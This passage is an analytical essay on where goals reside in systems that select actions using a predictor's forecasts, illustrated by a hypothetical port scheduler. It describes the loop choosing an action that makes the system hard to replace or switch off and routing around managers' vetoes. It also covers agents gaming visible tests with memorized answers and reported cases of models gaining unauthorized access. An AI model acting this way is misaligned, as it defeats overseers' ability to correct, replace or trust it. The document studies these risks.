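Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected result if the original model $\pi$ makes every choice from situation $s$ onward, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected result if action $a$ is taken first and $\pi$ makes every choice after that. An action's advantage is the difference, $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. If the original model would succeed half the time and an action would raise that to 55 per cent, the action's advantage is 0.05. Bhandari and colleagues prove that the whole system does at least as well as the original model if the actions it selects have an average advantage of zero or more in the situations it reaches.

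Selection also led the agents to follow instructions more closely, test their work better and repeat failed commands less often. But the selecting models were more capable than the ones proposing actions, so some of the gain may have come from their better judgement. The selecting models also chose directly between actions instead of maximizing a numerical forecast.

A narrower criterion gave worse results. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build 30 programs and compared three ways of searching for better versions. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set that combined those features. One agent, Claude Code, passed nearly all the visible tests under every search method but scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. More search didn't reliably close such gaps, and the largest often grew. In an extreme case, an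 agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs.

The visible tests are like the port's tampered counter. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a similar problem that arises just from choosing among more answers. When an imperfect scoring model picked the best of $N$ answers to school-level mathematics problems, accuracy first rose as $N$ grew, then fell.

Best-of-$N$ selection and search can give different results even when they use the same model and the same number of samples. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), GPT-5 proposed ideas for training a small language model. Search that built on earlier results beat choosing the best of up to 240 independent ideas. But *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* finds that search can hurt even with a highly accurate model, because the estimates of later value may be too high for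 unfamiliar actions.

These comparisons show that selection can strongly change how well a system performs and how often it exploits a bad measure. None of them measured how often a system gains power.

### Why today's agents are weak evidence

Developers have trained most current agents by reinforcement on the outcomes of their actions, so a model may have learned to favour useful actions before anyone puts it in a loop. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in its tasks 0.6 per cent of the time and R1-Zero, a version with extra reinforcement learning, did so 13.9 per cent of the time. The comparison covers only one model family, but it suggests that training can create a tendency that an observer might attribute to the loop.

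Suppose a port's system chooses action a5 in 15 per cent of cases. A model trained on earlier successes might propose a5 that often without a loop, or an ordinary model might propose it only 1 per cent of the time and a loop that compared 16 proposals would return it about 15 per cent of the time. Both systems behave the same way, but removing the loop would fix only the second. Researchers could tell them apart by recording all the proposals, including those the loop rejected.

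Evidence from real incidents has the same difficulty. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic examined four serious cases in which Claude models exceeded the intended limits of their tasks during security exercises by gaining unauthorized access to outside systems. It concluded that the models were reckless in pursuing their assigned tasks, but found no evidence of goals beyond those tasks.

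These exercises can't show whether a pure predictor in an argmax loop would do the same. The models chose their own actions after training that included reinforcement learning, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause in that training for the biased reasoning it found. The exercises also required the models to break into a computer, so gaining access was part of the assignment. A clean test would need a task that the system could complete without gaining extra power.

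## Which part of the system has the goal

An experiment could show that a port's system reliably picks the action with the highest container forecast without showing which part of the system has the goal. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for having a goal, and most of these tests give different results for the predictor alone, the argmax code alone and the combined system.

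### Explaining behaviour by a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people are justified in attributing a goal to something when doing so helps them predict its behavior. He called this the intentional stance. The alternatives are to predict the behavior from the laws of physics or from the thing's design. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses two of his examples. Saying that a stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "start heating when the room is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

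The intentional stance works well for the port's combined system. Someone who knows ports, and knows that the system is trying to get more containers, can often predict its choice without reading any code. The argmax code alone can be explained without a goal, since it just returns the option with the largest number. The predictor is a borderline case, like the thermostat. We can predict its answers by assuming that it tries to be accurate, or by assuming that it returns the average that the evidence supports. But if we assumed that it wants more containers, we would wrongly expect it to understate the risk of a5, the action that makes the scheduling system hard to replace or switch off, in order to get a5 past a veto.

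Orseau and colleagues turned the idea into a calculation. A "device" explanation of some behaviour is a rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" explanation is a goal that the system pursues, perhaps with mistakes. If both start with even odds, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the behaviour averaged over possible goals, and $M_d$ is its probability averaged over possible rules. They tried this on an object moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the object ran in circles, the odds favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured an agent by about 940 to one. An object that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent.

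An observer at the port might watch the system make 20 decisions, each in different circumstances, and see it pick the best of five actions for containers every time. If the observer considers 100 possible goals, only one of which fits, and every possible rate of mistakes, this behaviour has a probability of about 1/100 × 1/21 under the goal explanations. Under rules that need a separate response for each new circumstance, it has a probability of $(1/5)^{20}$. The odds favour an agent by about 45 billion to one.

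This calculation uses only behaviour, so it can't show where in the system the goal is. Orseau and colleagues note that AlphaGo's policy network plays Go at a high level without any search. The intentional stance still suits it, because "it wants to win" is a much simpler description than a list of its weights. Similarly, the observer at the port couldn't tell whether the system had compared forecasts or memorized good answers.

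### Changing what the actions lead to

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Agents* that a method based only on behaviour could wrongly classify a rock as an agent if it happened to be the perfect size to block a pipe. They instead test whether a system would act differently if it knew that its actions had different effects. The rock fails this test because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

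In one of their examples, a mouse on ice chooses whether to go left or right. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.7. If the ice changed so that the mouse usually slid the opposite way, a mouse that knew this would go left.

The port's combined system passes this test. When a crane broke down, for example, the loop stopped choosing the longer night shift (a3). The argmax code alone doesn't pass, because it responds only to the numbers it receives. The predictor's actions are its answers, so it passes if it would change its answers when their effects changed. Suppose that, with a one-day target, the managers rewired the loop to pick the action with the lowest forecast. A predictor that had the goal of maximizing containers would then report the lowest number for a3, the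 best action. An honest predictor would still report 10,900 containers for a3, and the port would carry out a4, the worst action for the day.

Kenton and colleagues analyse actor-critic reinforcement learning, which closely resembles the port's system. A critic estimates the reward from each action, and an actor picks the action with the highest estimate. A detailed model of this system contains two agents. The critic tries to match its estimates to the actual reward, the actor tries to maximize the critic's estimate, and neither has the reward itself as its goal. A coarser model, which leaves out the critic's estimates, contains a single agent that tries to get the reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models. They warn against treating the critic as the only agent and concluding that the system isn't trying to influence the world. Applying a safety argument about the predictor to the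 whole port would be much the same mistake.

They count the critic as an agent because it optimizes the accuracy of its estimates. Whether a system that no longer learns counts as an agent can depend on whether the process that created it is included. A simple thermostat fails their test on its own but passes together with its designers, who would have built it differently if the heater cooled the room and they knew it. Similarly, a predictor would become part of an agent if its developers kept only the versions that raised the container count. Consequence-invariant training forbids that kind of selection.

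Another of their examples is a system that maximizes a forecast instead of the real result. In an earlier paper, Kenton's co-author Tom Everitt and other researchers proposed that a content recommender should maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if developers trained that model on past users' clicks, a change in how content influences people would also change the predictions, and therefore the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the recommender would be influencing people in a goal-directed way, even though it is scored only on predicted clicks.

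Whether the port's system adapts also depends on the wording of its questions. Suppose the managers keep the usual schedule whenever the loop returns a5. If the question is what happens when the port carries out a5, the forecast stays at 4.45 million containers for the year, and the loop keeps returning a5. If the question is what happens when the loop returns a5, the forecast falls to 3.65 million, and the loop works around the managers' decision by returning a4, control of the customs budget, instead.

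### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). In words, it is how much better someone can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. The assumed system can have any level of skill but is otherwise as random as possible. For one decision among $n$ options,

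$$\text{MEG} = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ln p_\beta(\text{choice})\right] - \ln\frac{1}{n}, \qquad p_\beta(\text{choice}) \propto e^{\beta\,U(\text{choice})}$$

Here $U$ is the expected score of a choice, and $\beta$ represents skill. When $\beta$ is 0, the model chooses at random, and as $\beta$ rises it chooses the best option more often.

Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes toward it 80 per cent of the time. The best goal-based model also goes toward it 80 per cent of the time, so its average log-probability is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2$, or −0.50. A random guess gives $\ln 0.5$, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

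The port's system, with five actions and a one-day target, always picks a3 and scores $\ln 5$, or 1.61, the maximum for five options. If the argmax code received random numbers instead of forecasts, it would pick each action equally often and score zero. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't be goal-directed toward something it doesn't affect, so a predictor whose forecasts nobody uses also scores zero for containers.

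When the managers connect the predictor to the loop, its score rises from zero to 1.61 if an observer treats its forecasts as the decision, although nothing inside it has changed. Its accurate forecasts are among the fifth of all possible forecasts that make the loop choose a3. If the managers then reverse the loop, the same forecasts lead to a4, the worst action for the day. The score stays at 1.61, because the measure treats reliably getting the worst outcome as just as goal-directed as reliably getting the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version of the measure, which would give −1.61. The honest predictor can therefore appear strongly for or against containers, depending only on the code that uses its forecasts.

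### Where to draw the boundary

Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that nobody can measure agency without first making choices of this kind. They start from a definition with four conditions: an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal.

An observer has to make a choice before judging any of the four properties. For example, the observer might draw the boundary around a person using a stick to include the stick or leave it out. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could count as having that goal. A program that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule linking inputs to outputs has to change.

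Abel and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too strong in the port's case. Managers who draw the boundary around the predictor will know what it forecasts, but they need to include the loop to predict that the system will choose a5. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose between frames, but suggest predictive power as one possible principle. By that principle, the boundary around the combined system is clearly better for predicting what will happen to the port.

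### Swapping the parts

A simpler test is to change one part at a time and see what happens. The table starts from accurate forecasts and a one-year target.

| Change | Action carried out | Containers in the year (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| None | a5: make the system hard to replace or switch off | 4,450 |
| Use a one-day target | a3: extend the night shift | 3,900 |
| Replace the predictor with random numbers | Each of the five equally often | 4,016 on average |
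| Remove the argmax | None, so the usual schedule continues | 3,650 |

Changing the target makes the system pursue a different aim just as competently, giving up 550,000 containers over the year to gain 1,000 on the first day. Replacing the predictor leaves the aim in the code but removes the system's ability to achieve it. Removing the argmax leaves only a table of forecasts, so neither the aim nor the competence shows in behaviour.

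This supports the view that the goal is specified in one place, the scoring rule and its date, but takes effect only in the whole system. It also fits Carlsmith's point that a planner can consist of parts that don't plan.

The separation isn't perfect, because "containers" in the code refers to whatever the predictor forecasts under that name. If the developers substituted a predictor that forecast the reading on the gate counter, the loop would choose actions that made the counter register every container twice. The loop's code would be unchanged and the system would be just as competent, but it would have a different aim. So the predictor determines part of what the goal means, even if it has no goal of its own.

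### A classifier of chess moves

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and contrasts it with a classifier that learns from observations. A sympathetic commenter on the paper's online summary thought this distinction was too sharp. The commenter argued that one could easily train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality, and that it would count as an agent only because people call its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications". If so, knowing that a model is only a classifier or a predictor is very little evidence about whether it is an agent.

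DeepMind has built a model much like this. As *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* explains, it predicts which of 128 ranges contains the winning probability that the chess engine Stockfish would give. Choosing moves by these ratings produces strong play. But with a king and rook against a lone king, the model may not distinguish between moves that lead to checkmate, so it can keep switching between winning lines and never finish the game. DeepMind let Stockfish finish some games in which the best moves all had a winning probability above 99 per cent.

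The commenter is right that the classifier itself doesn't change when somebody starts playing its top-rated moves. But more than a label has changed, because an argmax loop now picks the highest-rated move and plays it. Another participant replied that an agent's outputs depend on what people will do with them, while an oracle's depend only on what is true. If somebody played the classifier's lowest-rated moves, it would give the same ratings and lose, whereas an agent that wanted to win would change its ratings.

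The distinction is therefore important for understanding the model, but it guarantees nothing about a system that uses the model. It is harder to answer the commenter's later point that people can easily build some kind of agent by accident once there is a consistent path from an oracle's answers to the world. The port's managers might do so just by requiring staff to always carry out the top-ranked plan.

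The online post *Chess bots do not have goals* expresses doubt that a program trained to win at chess would try to win at anything in the real world. A reply suggests that a much more general AI would be as relentless in the real world as Stockfish is at chess. At the port, the loop's domain depends on its forecasts and its list of actions. Both include the customs budget and the replacement of the scheduling system, so its choices can extend well beyond cranes.

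### The people who chose the target

One could also say that the goal belongs to the managers, who decided that the system should count containers. Abel and colleagues observe that when a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the source of the action is the ball and its operator. The law partly supports this view. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that a legal agent agrees to act on somebody else's behalf and under their control, whereas software does not agree to anything.

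The managers set the target, but they would have refused a5, so their goals don't explain why the system chose it. A wrecking ball's operator decides where to swing it, whereas the loop can find a way of raising the count that the managers never considered. The combined system pursues only the count, while the managers want more containers along with many other things, including being able to replace the system.

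### Persistence and self-maintenance

Other accounts require more of an agent. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) describes an influential "weak notion of agency" from 1995, which requires a system to act autonomously, interact with other agents, respond to its surroundings and take the initiative. One description in *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents* (2009) distinguishes agents from subroutines by their persistence, and adds that agents have their own agendas. Some theorists of biology go further and require an agent to help maintain itself, as a bacterium does by swimming toward food.

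A single pass of the port's loop compares five forecasts, returns an action and ends, so by these standards it is only a subroutine. If the managers ran it every morning with the same target, the combined system would be persistent. It would still have no goal of maintaining itself, because the loop would preserve itself only when doing so raised the forecast count.

But a single pass through the loop is enough to choose a5, which then makes the scheduling system hard to remove. The system would persist as a result of the choice, even though making the choice didn't require persistence. Someone who reserves the word "agent" for persistent or living systems can consistently deny that the port has one, but the managers will find the system just as hard to replace.

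### A predictor that contains a planner

To forecast what a rival port will do, a good predictor might have to work out the rival's best plan, so it could contain a procedure that searches over actions. This doesn't necessarily give the predictor a goal, just as a chess commentator can work out White's best move without wanting White to win. However, the commenter on Scientist AI worried that a model trained to predict deceptive agents might, by analogy, learn to deceive.

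Kenton and colleagues' test can help distinguish these cases. A researcher could change what people will do with a forecast without changing the correct answer. The predictor's answers should stay the same if the planner inside it only models the rival, but they may change if the planner selects answers for their effects. But a hidden planner might behave well in every test and differently afterwards. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only situations in which people observe the system. They think reverse-engineering a network's algorithm could do better, though in 2024 they considered that research to be at a very early stage.

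If every question has one correct answer and the predictor always gives it, a planner inside the predictor can't steer anything. It gains some freedom when several answers would be acceptable, such as when a forecast can make itself come true. The commenter adds that several models of the world might fit the data equally well but give different answers to any question the data don't settle.

The substitution test also gives a different result if the managers ask the predictor what the best possible manager would do and then carry out the answer. The predictor then does the maximizing, as in the proposal for reward-free agents, so removing the argmax from the scaffold makes no difference. The goal is in the wording of the question and in how the predictor interprets "best".

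### Audit and responsibility

When the argmax is ordinary code, an auditor can read the target, its date and the list of actions. The auditor can also swap the target, as in the substitution test, to check whether anything else affects the choices. If the managers changed the target from containers to the lowest probability of serious harm and the loop still returned a5, something other than the visible target would be affecting the result, perhaps a fault in the forecasts.

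The auditor also has to trace what the loop's choices can cause. *AgentFlow* (2026) gives the example of a program with two AI agents that share a memory. One can search the web and hand tasks to the other, which can send emails if somebody approves. The source code sets up these connections, but an ordinary analysis of function calls and variables can miss them. At the port, an auditor who read only the scoring rule could overlook a setting that lets the loop sign contracts.

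The auditor can look for signs of a one-year goal before the year is over. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if today's choices affect the year's count only through the state of the port tomorrow, the system is at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's state as toward the count. The auditor could therefore detect within days that a system keeps making itself harder to replace, if they measure how easily the managers could replace it.

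Readable code also makes it easier to decide who is responsible for what. The managers who chose the target should answer for what it rewards, and whoever gave the loop access to the port's contracts should answer for letting it act on its choices. The predictor's developers should answer for its accuracy and for what it counts as a container. If the predictor had correctly put the probability of serious harm from a5 at 0.20 and the managers had left that number out of the loop, the managers couldn't reasonably blame the developers for the choice of a5.
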